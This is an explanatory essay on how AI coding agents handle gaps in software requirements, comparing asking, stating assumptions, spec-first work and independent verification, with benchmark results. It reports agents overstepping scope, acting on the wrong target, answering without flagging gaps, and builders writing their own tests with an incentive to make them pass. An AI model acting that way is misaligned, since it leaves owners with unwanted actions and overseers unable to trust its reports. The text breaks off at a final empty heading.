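# How AI agents handle gaps in software requirements, and what happens to their guesses in automated pipelines

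## What it means for a requirement to leave a case open

In software engineering, a requirement is a condition that somebody wants a program to make true in the world, such as that a lift comes to the floor where a passenger pressed the button, or that a theatre never sells the same seat twice. A specification is the written statement of what the program itself must do to bring that about. Specifications leave things out. The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) argued in *The meaning of requirements* that this happens because most programs act on some part of the world that nobody has formalised, so any general statement about it can run into special cases without limit. A human programmer who reaches such a case can decide what to do or ask someone. AI systems that write software now reach many of these cases first. They can also ask, or they can fill the gap themselves, with or without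 reporting it. When several such systems work in sequence, each one builds on whatever the one before it chose.

### Coding agents and pipelines

A coding agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) connected to tools that act on a computer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which it works. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to another service. The harness, the software around the model that holds its tools, instructions and permissions, runs the proposal and returns the result. The model reads the result and proposes the next step, and this repeats until the turn ends. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all work this way. The model can also choose to ask the user a question as its next step (She, Liang and Kang, 2026, *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*),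 though this only helps if someone is there to answer.

The harness also determines how much a person sees. Ji and colleagues describe a range of settings in which a person confirms every action, the harness approves low-risk edits itself, or the agent runs unattended, sometimes inside an isolated copy of the system. Confirming an action is a weaker safeguard against gaps than it looks, because a permission prompt covers only whether an edit may go ahead, not which rule the owner wanted. A person can easily approve a change to a billing file without noticing that it sets a policy.

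A pipeline is a chain of agents or stages, each working from the previous one's output. Typically, one agent turns a request into a specification, another builds from it, and others test and review. Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* that GitHub's Spec Kit, a toolkit for this style of work, makes specification, plan, tasks and implementation separate steps. Their own scheme covers more of a program's life, from intent through delegation, verification and integration to operation. Closing a gap takes the least work at the intent stage, because that is when people decide what a change is for, what counts as success and which outcomes they forbid.

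The builder writes the program, and the verifier produces evidence about whether it meets the specification. One agent often fills both roles. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes as typical a workflow in which the agent that implements the specification also writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures and reports the work ready. The expected output in a test is called its oracle, and it determines which result counts as correct.

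### Ambiguous, underspecified, undefined

Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more. A customer buys three items at $40 each, for a total of $120, and pays $108 after the discount. She then returns one item. The specification's only rule about returns is that the shop refunds returned items.

A competent programmer could defend either of two amounts for her refund. If the shop returns the price she paid for the item, she gets a third of $108, which is $36. If the shop withdraws the discount because the order is now worth only $80, she owes $80 for the two items she keeps and gets back $108 − $80 = $28.

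There are three different things one might mean by calling that sentence incomplete, and they come apart in other examples.

An *ambiguous requirement* is one whose wording has two or more readings. Jackson observed that words such as "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and even to one speaker at different times. He also asked whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, which an airline's programmers would have to know. "Refund" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the price of the returned item or the difference between what the customer paid and what the remaining goods cost.

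An *underspecified requirement* lacks information needed to determine what should be done, even after the agent has considered the available context. She and colleagues describe ambiguity as a property of language, while underspecification arises between a request and its context. The same sentence can therefore be underspecified in one project and adequate in another. If the shop's code repository contains a returns policy with a worked example, the word "refund" is still ambiguous, but an agent that reads the policy no longer has to guess what it means. A request can also be unambiguous but underspecified. An instruction to run an analysis on the customer table has one plain meaning, but an agent with access to two databases, each with a customer table, still cannot tell which table to use.

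An *undefined case* is an input or situation for which the specification gives no required behaviour. The specification may still be clear about everything it does cover. Sion and April give small examples from services they used in a study of independent verification. One specification left open whether an empty idempotency key is valid. An idempotency key is a label that a client attaches to a payment request so that a retry does not charge the customer twice. Another specification required matching that ignores upper and lower case, but left open what this means outside the basic Latin characters.

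The refund sentence has all three defects. "Refund" has two readings, the shop (let us suppose) has no policy document that settles which is meant, and the sentence doesn't define the amount due when a return takes an order below $100.

Researchers define these terms differently. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for turning complete tasks into incomplete ones, uses "underspecification" only for requests that an agent cannot fulfil without the missing information. It uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several readings, each leading to a different but possibly complete answer. By these definitions, the refund sentence would count only as ambiguous, because a program that pays $36 is complete. I would argue that She and colleagues' broader sense of "underspecification" suits software better, because a complete program that pays $36 is still wrong for a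 shop owner who wanted it to pay $28.

Pu and colleagues also classify what a request may lack: its goal (what to deliver), an input (which file or database), context (who "the team" is) or, as in the shop's case, a constraint (which threshold or rule applies).

The gap affects far fewer cases than the sentence that contains it. Suppose the customer had bought four items, $160 at list price and $144 after the discount, and returned one. Refunding the price she paid for it gives her $36. Under the other rule, the remaining $120 still earns the discount and costs $108, so she gets $144 − $108, which is also $36. On an order that never reached $100, both rules refund the full $40. They differ only when a return carries the order across the $100 threshold, by 10% of the list price of the goods she keeps, or $8 in the original example. A tester who tries a few ordinary returns will see nothing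 wrong with either rule.

Choosing a rule can also create a new gap. Suppose a customer pays $94.50 for a $105 order after the discount, then returns a $10 item. She keeps $95 worth of goods and no longer qualifies for the discount, so under the second rule she owes the shop 50 cents. The shop presumably does not want that, but nobody has written that down.

### Sorting gaps by what happens

Most gaps do not matter. A common way to identify those that do is to classify gaps by outcome. A gap is benign if any reading works, divergent if runs end differently, and outcome-critical if the task fails without the missing fact. Pu and colleagues measure this by removing information from a task, letting an agent attempt what remains several times, and recording each run's end state, meaning the list of checkpoints it passed and failed.

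| Class | Successful runs | End states across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | at least one | all the same |
| Divergent | at least one | more than one |
| Outcome-critical | none | any |
| New task | none | all the same, and valid for the shortened request |

The last row is for deletions that leave a different but sensible request. If someone removes the age range from "find all users between 18 and 34", an agent will return all users, which correctly fulfills the remaining request. Pu and colleagues use a language model as a judge to identify these cases, then drop them.

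"Benign" has a weaker meaning here than in everyday use, because it establishes only that agents reliably succeeded. That can happen because every reading was acceptable or because every run happened to pick the reading the task's author had in mind. The classes also depend on an answer key. Suppose ten agents build the refund feature, and all ten versions pay $36. If the shop wanted $36, the gap is benign. If the shop wanted $28, all ten fail in the same way while doing what the sentence literally asks, and the procedure would probably discard the case as a new task. The gap shows up as divergent only if the ten disagree. Agreement between agents is therefore poor evidence that a gap was harmless.

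### Who has the missing fact, and what an agent can do

An agent can fill some gaps by reading more. Pu and colleagues account for this when choosing what to remove. A language model rates each piece of information 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (would the task fail without it?) and for guessability (could an agent infer it from context?). The method then ranks the pieces by criticality × (1 − guessability), so a vital fact scores 0 if an agent can recover it from its surroundings and 1 if it exists nowhere else.

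Wang and Liu's running example contains both kinds. An order system marks each order as active or cancelled, and "cancelled" covers both customers who changed their minds and orders that closed automatically when payment timed out. The owner wants a separate status, "expired", for the second group. An agent can search the code for every place that uses the old status and check whether past records distinguish the two reasons. But it can't learn from the code what should happen if a successful payment arrives just after an order expires, and the owner may not have thought about that case. Wang and Liu list "fast implementation of undecided semantics" among the typical failures of agentic development. A clarifying question requests information that somebody already has, so when nobody has decided, the agent needs to escalate the matter to a person with the authority to decide it.

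Even when the repository seems to contain an answer, the evidence can be weak. Old code that withdraws discounts on exchanges shows what an earlier programmer did, but that programmer may have been guessing.

Faced with the refund sentence, an agent has roughly five options:

- It can ask which rule the shop wants.
- It can pick the $36 rule, build it, and report the choice as a stated assumption.
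- It can pick the $36 rule and build it without a word, which is a guess.
- It can refuse, declining the task without asking anything.
- It can defer, for instance by handing back a plan or an analysis and stopping there.

Ji and colleagues classify runs in which the agent took no action as asking, refusing or deferring. Stating an assumption would not fit any of these categories, because the agent goes ahead. Stating the assumption produces the same code as guessing without saying so, but it gives the owner a chance to object before customers start returning things.

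For some requests, guessing is more clearly unacceptable. She and her colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent then pays the user's overdue tickets. "Handle" could mean paying, but it could also mean rejecting the request or only notifying the user. They think the agent should have shown the user the pending requests and asked what to do.

### Meeting the specification and missing the requirement

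Requirements engineering has had a precise account of this problem since the 1990s. Zave recounts that she and Jackson arrived at it after years of puzzling over basic questions, and published the mature version in 1997 as "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". One of its purposes was to determine when the work on requirements is finished. In the notation of Sion and April there are four parts:

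- R, the requirement: what the owner wants to be true in the world.
- S, the specification: what the program must do.
- W, the environment assumptions: what people take to be true of the world whatever the program does.
- P, the program.

Correct development then needs two conditions:

S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

The first condition is that R follows from S and W together, so the owner gets what she wanted whenever the assumptions hold and the program behaves as specified. The second is that the program does behave as specified.

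Jackson's lift example shows why W is needed. The requirement is that the car stops at the floor, but the program can only read a sensor and switch a motor. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough. If a worn brake lets the car coast 12 inches, the program still meets its specification, but the fault in W leaves passengers with a step of nearly four inches.

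In the refund case, the fault lies in S. Suppose the shop wanted $28, and the program pays $36. The specification requires a refund and the program gives one, so P ⊨ S holds. All the assumptions about the world hold too, since the item came back and the payment provider moved the money. R still fails, so S and W never implied R. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach students to look for one of three faults when this implication fails: the requirement is wrong or unreasonable, the specified system does too little, or the assumptions about the environment are too weak. The refund sentence has the second fault.

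In any undefined case, the specification S excludes nothing, so whatever the program does there is consistent with S. R follows from S only if the owner would accept every one of those behaviours. Sometimes she would, and then the gap is benign in the everyday sense. If she would object to even one, a program can satisfy S completely and still do something she doesn't want.

Sion and April call the distance between R and S the requirement gap, and the distance between S and P the conformance gap. Checking a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. A verifier that tests for $36 will pass the program, and the shop will keep paying out $8 too much. A verifier that tests for $28 will fail the program, even though the specification allows $36. A test that rejects behaviour the specification permits has a false oracle. The $28 test happens to match what the shop wanted,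 but the verifier had no more basis for choosing $28 than the builder had for choosing $36.

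## Four views on what an agent should do with a gap

People who write about coding agents disagree about who should fill a gap such as the missing refund rule, and when. Some want the agent to stop and ask. OpenAI, in most of its advice to programmers, wants the agent to make a reasonable choice and continue. Advocates of spec-driven development want the owner to fill the gap before the agent starts. Sion and April expect some gaps to remain despite all of this, so they want someone other than the builder to look for them before a person approves the release.

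### Stop and ask

The case for asking is that the people requesting the software have information the agent lacks. For example, a shop decides whether to withdraw its discount after a return, and an agent cannot work out that decision by thinking harder. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test of how well coding agents clarify vague instructions, treats a request such as "optimize system performance" as the start of a conversation, not a final specification. A human developer would want to know which operation is slow and how fast it needs to be.

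A wrong guess wastes whatever the agent builds on it, and it can also do harm. The agent that paid a user's overdue tickets because he told it to "handle" a request had spent his money before he could object. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

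Li and colleagues also blame the way researchers test agents. Most coding benchmarks score the program an agent returns, with no penalty for a guess and no credit for a question. Developers who tune their agents to do well on these benchmarks will get agents that guess. Li and colleagues think this produces code that users did not want and reduces users' trust, so researchers should score the conversation as well as the code.

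They don't want an agent to ask about everything. They consider one precise question more useful than ten vague ones, and their score, efficiency-adjusted recall, reflects this preference. For each missing fact the agent recovers, the score adds 1/log₂(t + 1), where t is the conversation turn in which the agent got the answer. It then divides the sum by the number of missing facts. An answer is worth 1 in the first turn, about 0.63 in the second, and 0.5 in the third. A fact the agent never recovers is worth 0.

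Suppose an agent needs to know what type of data a list holds and which way to sort it. If it asks both questions in its first message, it scores 1. If it asks about the data type, waits, and gets the sort order only in the third turn, it scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If it asks about the data type and guesses the sort order, it scores 0.5, so asking late still scores higher than guessing. However, the score penalizes extra turns but not extra questions, so an agent could send forty questions at once and get full marks as long as the two that mattered were among them. That would not respect the user's attention in the sense Li and colleagues intend.

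Although choosing a sort order is very different from setting billing policy, Li and colleagues defend small examples by arguing that an agent that can't clarify the order of a list can't be trusted with architectural decisions. That seems right, but an agent that asks good questions about a list might still miss the ones that matter in a large codebase.

### Assume, report and carry on

Pu and colleagues point out that each question can interrupt the agent's run, delay the result and make a supervisor switch away from other work. The question is unnecessary if the gap is benign or the repository contains the answer. An owner may also not know what she wants until she sees it. The shop owner may never have thought about returns that take an order below $100, and a working refund screen that shows $36 could prompt an answer sooner than an abstract question about discount policy.

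OpenAI publishes advice along these lines for programmers, mostly as sample prompts to paste into their own applications. The current version, *Using GPT-6.2*, is undated, but Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the models' release to 17 November 2026. For unclear details, OpenAI suggests the instruction "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them". Under another sample prompt, the agent should stop to clarify only when the scope of the task changes significantly, when something concretely blocks it, when the user needs to resolve a decision, or before an irreversible or destructive action.

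OpenAI offers these prompts to correct a behavior it reports in GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it recommends for the most demanding work. If a request doesn't make clear what the user wants, Astra sometimes suggests what it could do next and then stops until the user agrees. A user at the keyboard can reply right away, but an overnight job could sit idle until morning. OpenAI therefore advises programmers whose agents work unsupervised to say in advance which outcome they want and which decisions need the user's input.

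The report also has to reach the owner. In another of the GPT-6.2 prompts, OpenAI tells the model to make its final answer complete on its own, because the application collapses earlier progress updates when that answer appears. An agent that mentions its refund rule only in a progress update has stated its assumption, but the owner will probably never read it.

OpenAI's earlier advice was blunter. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* included an optional prompt for greater autonomy with the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". In a cheat sheet on coding with the same model, OpenAI advised against asking people to confirm assumptions, because the agent "can always adjust later". For GPT-5.3-Codex, a later coding model, OpenAI recommended working from reasonable assumptions and not ending a turn with clarifications "unless truly blocked". The *Codex Prompting Guide*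 has the same wording. In the GPT-6.2 prompts, OpenAI still favours action but asks for assumptions that the owner can see and undo.

The same idea appears in the current Model Spec, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026. (Here "spec" means rules for a model's conduct, not a software specification.) OpenAI explains in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need good judgment for "situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a news report on the update, describes one of the new examples, in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes that assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

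That example is easy because the user reads the comparison straight away and can correct it in a sentence before anyone builds on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains more generally that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so readers learn little from them about what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

The refund rule is more difficult. Under OpenAI's GPT-6.2 prompts, the agent should not hand back "a routine decision" but should stop for a decision the user needs to resolve. The prompts include no test for telling the two apart. A programmer might call the refund formula routine, while an accountant probably would not. The assumption is reversible until the program goes live, since changing the program from $36 to $28 takes a few minutes. Once the shop has paid the extra $8 to several hundred customers, however, it is unlikely to get the money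 back, so a lot depends on whether the owner reads the agent's report before the program goes live.

### Settle it beforehand in the specification

Advocates of spec-driven development want to prevent gaps from reaching the agent at all. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) describes the specification as a contract between people and agents. The team keeps the specification under version control, like code, and derives the code, tests and documentation from it, so anyone can trace a line of the program back to the decision behind it.

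They contrast this with "vibe coding", in which a developer talks to an assistant in ordinary language and accepts whatever seems right. Díaz and colleagues grant that a capable developer working this way can finish in hours what once took days, but they object to the problems it leaves for the team. The same prompt can produce different code on another day. The reasons for a choice stay in a chat log that people rarely keep, and a developer who leaves takes the context with them. If someone later asks why the program refunds $36, the team has to reconstruct a conversation. If the rule were written down, they could point to it, and they would know what to change if it was wrong.

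The argument from review is about speed. Díaz and colleagues apply Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a whole process can get when only one part speeds up. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time between a request and a release, and agents make that part ten times faster. The whole process then takes 60% + 4% = 64% of its former time, so it is only about 1.6 times faster. Most of the remaining time goes to review, verification and integration. A reviewer who has no statement of intent must infer it from the changed lines, which slows review further. An hour spent on the refund rule at the start may save more than an hour later on.

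Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that little research supports their account. They draw mostly on practitioners' reports, talks, tools and early vision papers, and they present the account as a first step rather than a validated theory.

Writing a specification does not by itself settle the requirements if an AI system drafts it. An article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, expressing only its author's views, gives the example of an operations team that wants a weekly report. The team's notes mention a file format, a date filter and access rules, but nothing about duplicates. The AI's draft includes the line "remove duplicate records". It sounds sensible and nobody questions it, although two identical-looking rows might record two separate events. The author calls such places "confident gaps".

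The article proposes that the AI look for undecided matters before it drafts anything. The AI labels every statement as confirmed, assumed or unknown, and it must quote a source line for each confirmed item because it may mislabel its own assumptions as confirmed. Each open item is also listed with the person who should decide it. The team discusses the gaps that could change the scope of the work, people's permissions, or what the data or the outcome means. The AI writes acceptance criteria only after that discussion, using the team's recorded decisions. For the shop, whoever owns the returns policy would be asked about the refund rule before any agent had written code.

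### Look for gaps independently, and leave release to a person

Sion and April agree that a written specification gives people control over the start of the work. They object that it doesn't give them control over the end, because a person who sees only the builder's own passing tests still has to trust the builder.

They give three reasons not to rely on it. An agent that may stop once the tests pass has an incentive to make them pass, whether or not the program meets the specification. If the code and tests come from the same misreading, the tests will pass even though both are wrong. Even a builder that fully understands the specification will test only the behaviour it thought of, so a later change can break the rest without failing a test.

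The refund sentence leads to something close to that shared misreading. A builder that chose $36 will naturally write a test that expects $36. The sentence permits that amount, so the builder hasn't misread it, but the passing test makes an arbitrary choice look like an established rule.

Sion and April propose giving the search for evidence to a separate verifier. They adapt the idea from standards for critical software, which already require some verifiers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. In their version for agents, the verifier should not see the builder's conversation or reasoning, and the builder's control loop should not be able to start or stop the verifier. The verifier's objective also should not depend on the builder's success, because a verifier that gets a reward when the pipeline passes has the same incentive as the builder.

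An independent verifier may still not know what the owner wanted. In Sion and April's scheme, the verifier records an unresolved ambiguity as an open question in the Verification Contract, a document that lists what must be shown before release and that a person approves. For example, if a rule says that users can read only the documents they own, the verifier records the question of whether an administrator may read all documents, without choosing an answer. A person must judge whether the specification captures what the owner wants and accept whatever risks remain at release. If the builder made either judgment, it would be certifying its own work again.

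Agents write code faster than anyone can read it line by line, so in this view people should read the evidence instead, including a list of what nobody verified. Some mistaken assumptions would probably still survive until the program is in use. Incidents in production would then lead to new guarantees or new open questions in the contract.

### Where the views fit together

The four groups disagree partly because they have different situations in mind, though one company could face all four in a week. Li and colleagues picture a user in a conversation who can answer at once. OpenAI's strongest advice against stopping is for work that can proceed without supervision. Díaz and colleagues write about teams that have to maintain code after its first developer has left, and Sion and April write about releasing software that no person has read in full.

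OpenAI's advice combines the approaches. Its *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* offered a prompt that let the model respond to an ambiguous question by either asking up to three precise questions or presenting two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. For complex or ambiguous coding tasks, OpenAI recommends a planning mode in which Codex, its coding agent, gathers context and asks questions before it writes anything. A user with only a rough idea can also have Codex interview them and challenge their assumptions. The answers can then go into the plan the agent works from, which is close to what advocates of specifications want.

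OpenAI also describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits. An agent working on the refund feature could build the screen, the payment call and the receipt, and leave the formula until the owner replies. The agent then has less need to choose between asking and proceeding, at least when the gap affects only a small part of the work.

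Advocates of specifications also allow for questions. Díaz and colleagues include consultation requests, in which an agent asks for human input, among the versioned documents that connect people and agents, so that the question and its answer are kept after the chat ends. Sion and April's proposal builds on spec-driven development because their verifier needs a specification to verify against.

The views are harder to reconcile when the owner says nothing. Suppose the agent chooses $36 and no one responds. Under OpenAI's prompt, the assumption stands because the agent has stated it and the owner has not objected. The Thoughtworks author would keep it marked "assumed" until someone with the right knowledge confirmed it. Sion and April would list it as an open question for the person who decides on release. An agent that had stopped to ask would still be waiting for an answer.

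These differences may last a few minutes in a conversation, but in an unattended pipeline there is usually nobody to respond, so an assumption that stands unless someone objects becomes the input to the next stage.

### The questions of fact that divide them

Some of what remains is a judgment about how much risk to accept, and a shop's refunds can tolerate more of it than a hospital's drug doses. Most of it depends on facts that people can measure or reason about:

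- How often do agents guess? OpenAI's policy needs the agent to report its assumptions as well as make them. If agents often choose silently, a prompt that encourages assumptions may produce more choices without producing more reports.

- Do agents notice gaps? An agent that sees only one reading of "refund" has nothing to ask about and no assumption to state. Poor detection would undermine asking and reporting alike, and it would strengthen the case for having people or a separate verifier look for gaps.

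- What is a question worth? This depends on how much the answer improves the result and what the interruption costs. If a few good questions rescue most of the tasks that would otherwise fail, Li and colleagues are right to want them. If most questions concern benign gaps or facts in the repository, the agent should usually keep working.

- Can a specification be complete enough? Jackson's argument that special cases have no limit suggests that no specification will cover everything. Advocates of specifications need a weaker claim, that careful writing can remove most of the gaps that matter at a price teams will pay. Otherwise the agent still needs a policy for the rest.

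- Do later stages correct a guess? The promise that an agent "can always adjust later" assumes that somebody finds the mistake while it is still cheap to fix. If each stage treats the previous stage's choice as a requirement, the price of correction goes up as the work moves along, and an early question becomes a better bargain.

- What does a pass from another agent prove? A verifier that starts from the specification might expose the missing refund rule, or it might choose $36 for the same reasons the builder did. Sion and April's proposal depends on the first happening often enough to justify the expense, and on the person at the end being able to tell a verified requirement from a choice that two agents happened to share.

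## How often agents guess, and what makes them do it

When an agent has to pick one of several servers, branches or files, its choice leaves traces that researchers can count. Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that tests such choices in 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each job on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a real tool.

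For every job they wrote one fully explicit instruction, then made it vaguer along three axes:

- *Intent* (four levels) is how clearly the user says what to do. Higher levels drop the explanation and add hints that the agent is working on a live system.
- *Target* (four levels) is how precisely the instruction identifies the thing to act on. The lowest level gives its full, unique name. Higher levels use phrases such as "the old one", which fit several things.
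- *Blast radius* (two levels) is how far a mistake would spread. At the lower level the damage stays contained. At the higher level it reaches a shared or live system, and nobody can undo it.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per job and 2,208 prompts in total. The files, tools and correct action stay the same across all 32, so any consistent difference in behaviour must come from the wording. Each agent worked in an isolated container, and nobody confirmed its actions.

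An ordinary program scores each run by comparing the system's state before and after. A run is a "safe success" if the agent did the intended thing and nothing more. It is an "overstep" if the agent acted on the wrong object or did more than the job required, for example by deleting the right branch and its neighbour.

### Most actions went too far or hit the wrong thing

The paper's abstract gives the share of runs with a violation as 55.8–67.8%, counting only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, including those in which it asked or stopped, the share is 27.0–46.3%. The higher range is relevant to deciding whether to trust a change an agent has already made, and the lower one to estimating how often a vague request leads to a violation.

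| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked | Oversteps as a share of runs with an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |

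In the remaining runs the agent refused, deferred or stopped without a useful reply. Refusals were rare, at 2.5% or less everywhere.

The last column hardly varies in the first four rows, which means these agents chose about equally well once they acted on a vague instruction. They differed much more in whether they acted at all. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs, against about 48% for Haiku, which is why it had both the most oversteps overall and the most safe successes.

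An overstep differs slightly from a guess. The scoring is based on what changed on the system, so an agent that announced its assumption and then deleted the wrong branch counts the same as one that kept quiet. An agent that picked one of several candidates and happened to be right gets full marks. The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Three quarters of them don't fully name the target, because the design gives each level equal weight, and real users probably write vague and precise requests in other proportions.

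### A vague target did the most damage

Agents that acted hit the wrong target far more often when the target was described vaguely. With the target named in full, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, compared with 8.6% at the vaguest level. The share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%.

Agents did become a little more reluctant to act, but not nearly enough. They acted in 70.9% of runs with a named target and 59.5% with the vaguest one. Putting the two sets of figures together, 100 runs with a named target would contain about 48 safe successes and 23 oversteps, and 100 runs with the vaguest target about 5 safe successes and 54 oversteps. (These are pooled figures, and the pool leans towards DeepSeek-v4, the agent keenest to act.)

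Even a skilled agent could not have been reliable at that level, because "the old one" matched several objects. Ji and colleagues found in the logs that agents inferred a plausible object from their surroundings and acted on it without checking which one the user meant. Vague intent did less harm, presumably because an agent that knows exactly which object the user means can often work out what to do with it. Across the four levels of vague intent, safe successes fell from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which the agent took an action.

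Blast radius had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would spread to a shared system. A careful employee would hesitate much more in the second case. This comparison is a weaker test than the other two because it has only two levels, but the effect was close to zero in all five configurations.

Questions followed a similar pattern. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but as the intent became vaguer, they asked more often up to a point and then less. Haiku in Claude Code, for example, asked in 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and then 49.6% of runs as the intent became vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that sees several candidate branches can ask which one the user means, whereas a vague purpose gives it nothing definite to ask about. If they are right, agents may ask few questions about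 a gap like the shop's refund rule, because the repository doesn't list candidate rules and the agent would have to think of the second rule by itself.

How often agents exceeded the necessary scope also depended on the type of job. They did so in 16.0% of runs on jobs involving build and release steps, and in 59.8% on jobs involving deployment and traffic. Changing a traffic rule affects everything that passes through it, so even an edit aimed at a plausible target can affect much more than that target.

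### What the benchmark leaves out

UnderSpecBench tests small or inexpensive models, and it lets them run without supervision. A person who confirmed each action would catch some of the mistakes, though perhaps not many. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. (Many of those actions were presumably fine.)

Each job also has exactly one approved action, so an agent that does something different but defensible fails. At the vaguest target levels, the wording permits several choices, but only one is scored as correct. An agent can therefore score badly without having disobeyed anything, which makes the test a false oracle for the instruction, in the sense used earlier. The test is still a reasonable measure of whether the user got what she wanted, which is what Ji and colleagues set out to study.

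They left gaps about policy for later work. Refunding $36 instead of $28 is a business decision, unlike deleting the wrong branch, which mistakes one object for another. The results show that these agents readily act on incomplete instructions, but not how often they would settle a pricing rule without mentioning it. That rate could be higher or lower.

### Stronger and more recent models

There is less evidence on newer models. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents and cut each one partway through. Another model then continued the session by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. Each continuation lasted at most three exchanges and was steered towards one of three situations.

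In one of these, the user asks only "how" or "why" questions, such as "why is this slow?", and never requests a change. An agent that edits the code anyway has guessed that the question was an instruction. Kimi K3 did this about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate.

Across all three situations, though, the agents mostly kept to what the user had asked. A judge model scored how far each run went beyond the request, from 1 (least concerning) to 10, and the averages were 1.53 for Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra. About seven runs in ten scored 1. The situation affected the scores more than the choice of model did.

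These results are unlikely to come from agents behaving well because they knew they were being tested. In 900 runs, no agent said it was being evaluated, though five expressed some doubt. A judge model also rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals. An agent could still suspect a test without saying so.

The low averages don't prove that newer models guess less than those in UnderSpecBench. Ji and colleagues chose jobs that had gone wrong in real life and removed details from nearly all of the prompts. Lim and Neo continued ordinary programming sessions for a few turns, and most of these sessions presumably included plenty of context about what the user wanted. They also measured severity on a scale, while Ji and colleagues counted violations.

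*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests some of the strongest models of late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, on 100 programs that a client has described incompletely. Every agent goes through a clarification stage before it starts coding, so it doesn't have to decide whether a gap is worth an interruption. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents clarify requirements, but not how often they would have guessed without that stage.

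### Asking, stating an assumption, or neither

OpenAI's advice to make reasonable assumptions and state them works only if agents actually state them. UnderSpecBench does not record whether they do, but a study outside software does. It covers deep research agents, which search the web and scholarly papers over many steps and then write a long report with citations.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first collected 176 cases in which junior researchers had to rewrite a question to such an agent because their first version lacked a necessary detail. The missing detail was usually the scope (which period, place or population), a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks, checked the results by hand, and gave the original and edited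 questions to three agents.

They sorted the responses to the incomplete questions into three classes. In "Ask", the agent requests clarification. In "Assume", it recognises the gap, states an assumption and answers. In "Unaware", it answers with no sign of noticing the gap. The table gives the range of results across the three benchmarks for questions that had lost every kind of detail they contained.

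| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

So the most common response gave the user no warning. Users may see even fewer warnings than the study counted, because Wen and colleagues classified responses using the agent's recorded reasoning as well as its final answer, and users may never open the reasoning.

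The damage was also hard to detect by checking citations. On these questions, the answers' scores for covering what the user originally wanted to know fell by 26% to 65%, but the share of citations that supported the claims attached to them did not fall significantly. One question asked about using a nebulised drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

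In three of the four conditions, the runs in which agents stated an assumption lost more quality than the runs in which they didn't recognize the gap at all. This comparison is not good evidence against OpenAI's approach. The agents probably noticed the most serious gaps, as Wen and colleagues suggest, so the runs with stated assumptions would have had harder questions. The study also scored each answer before any user could correct the assumption behind it.

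The study is at best suggestive for software. A coding agent can often find a missing fact in the repository, and it may learn from a failing test that it made a wrong choice. When a user doesn't specify which patients she means, a deep research agent has no comparable way to find the answer or detect a wrong guess.

### The harness

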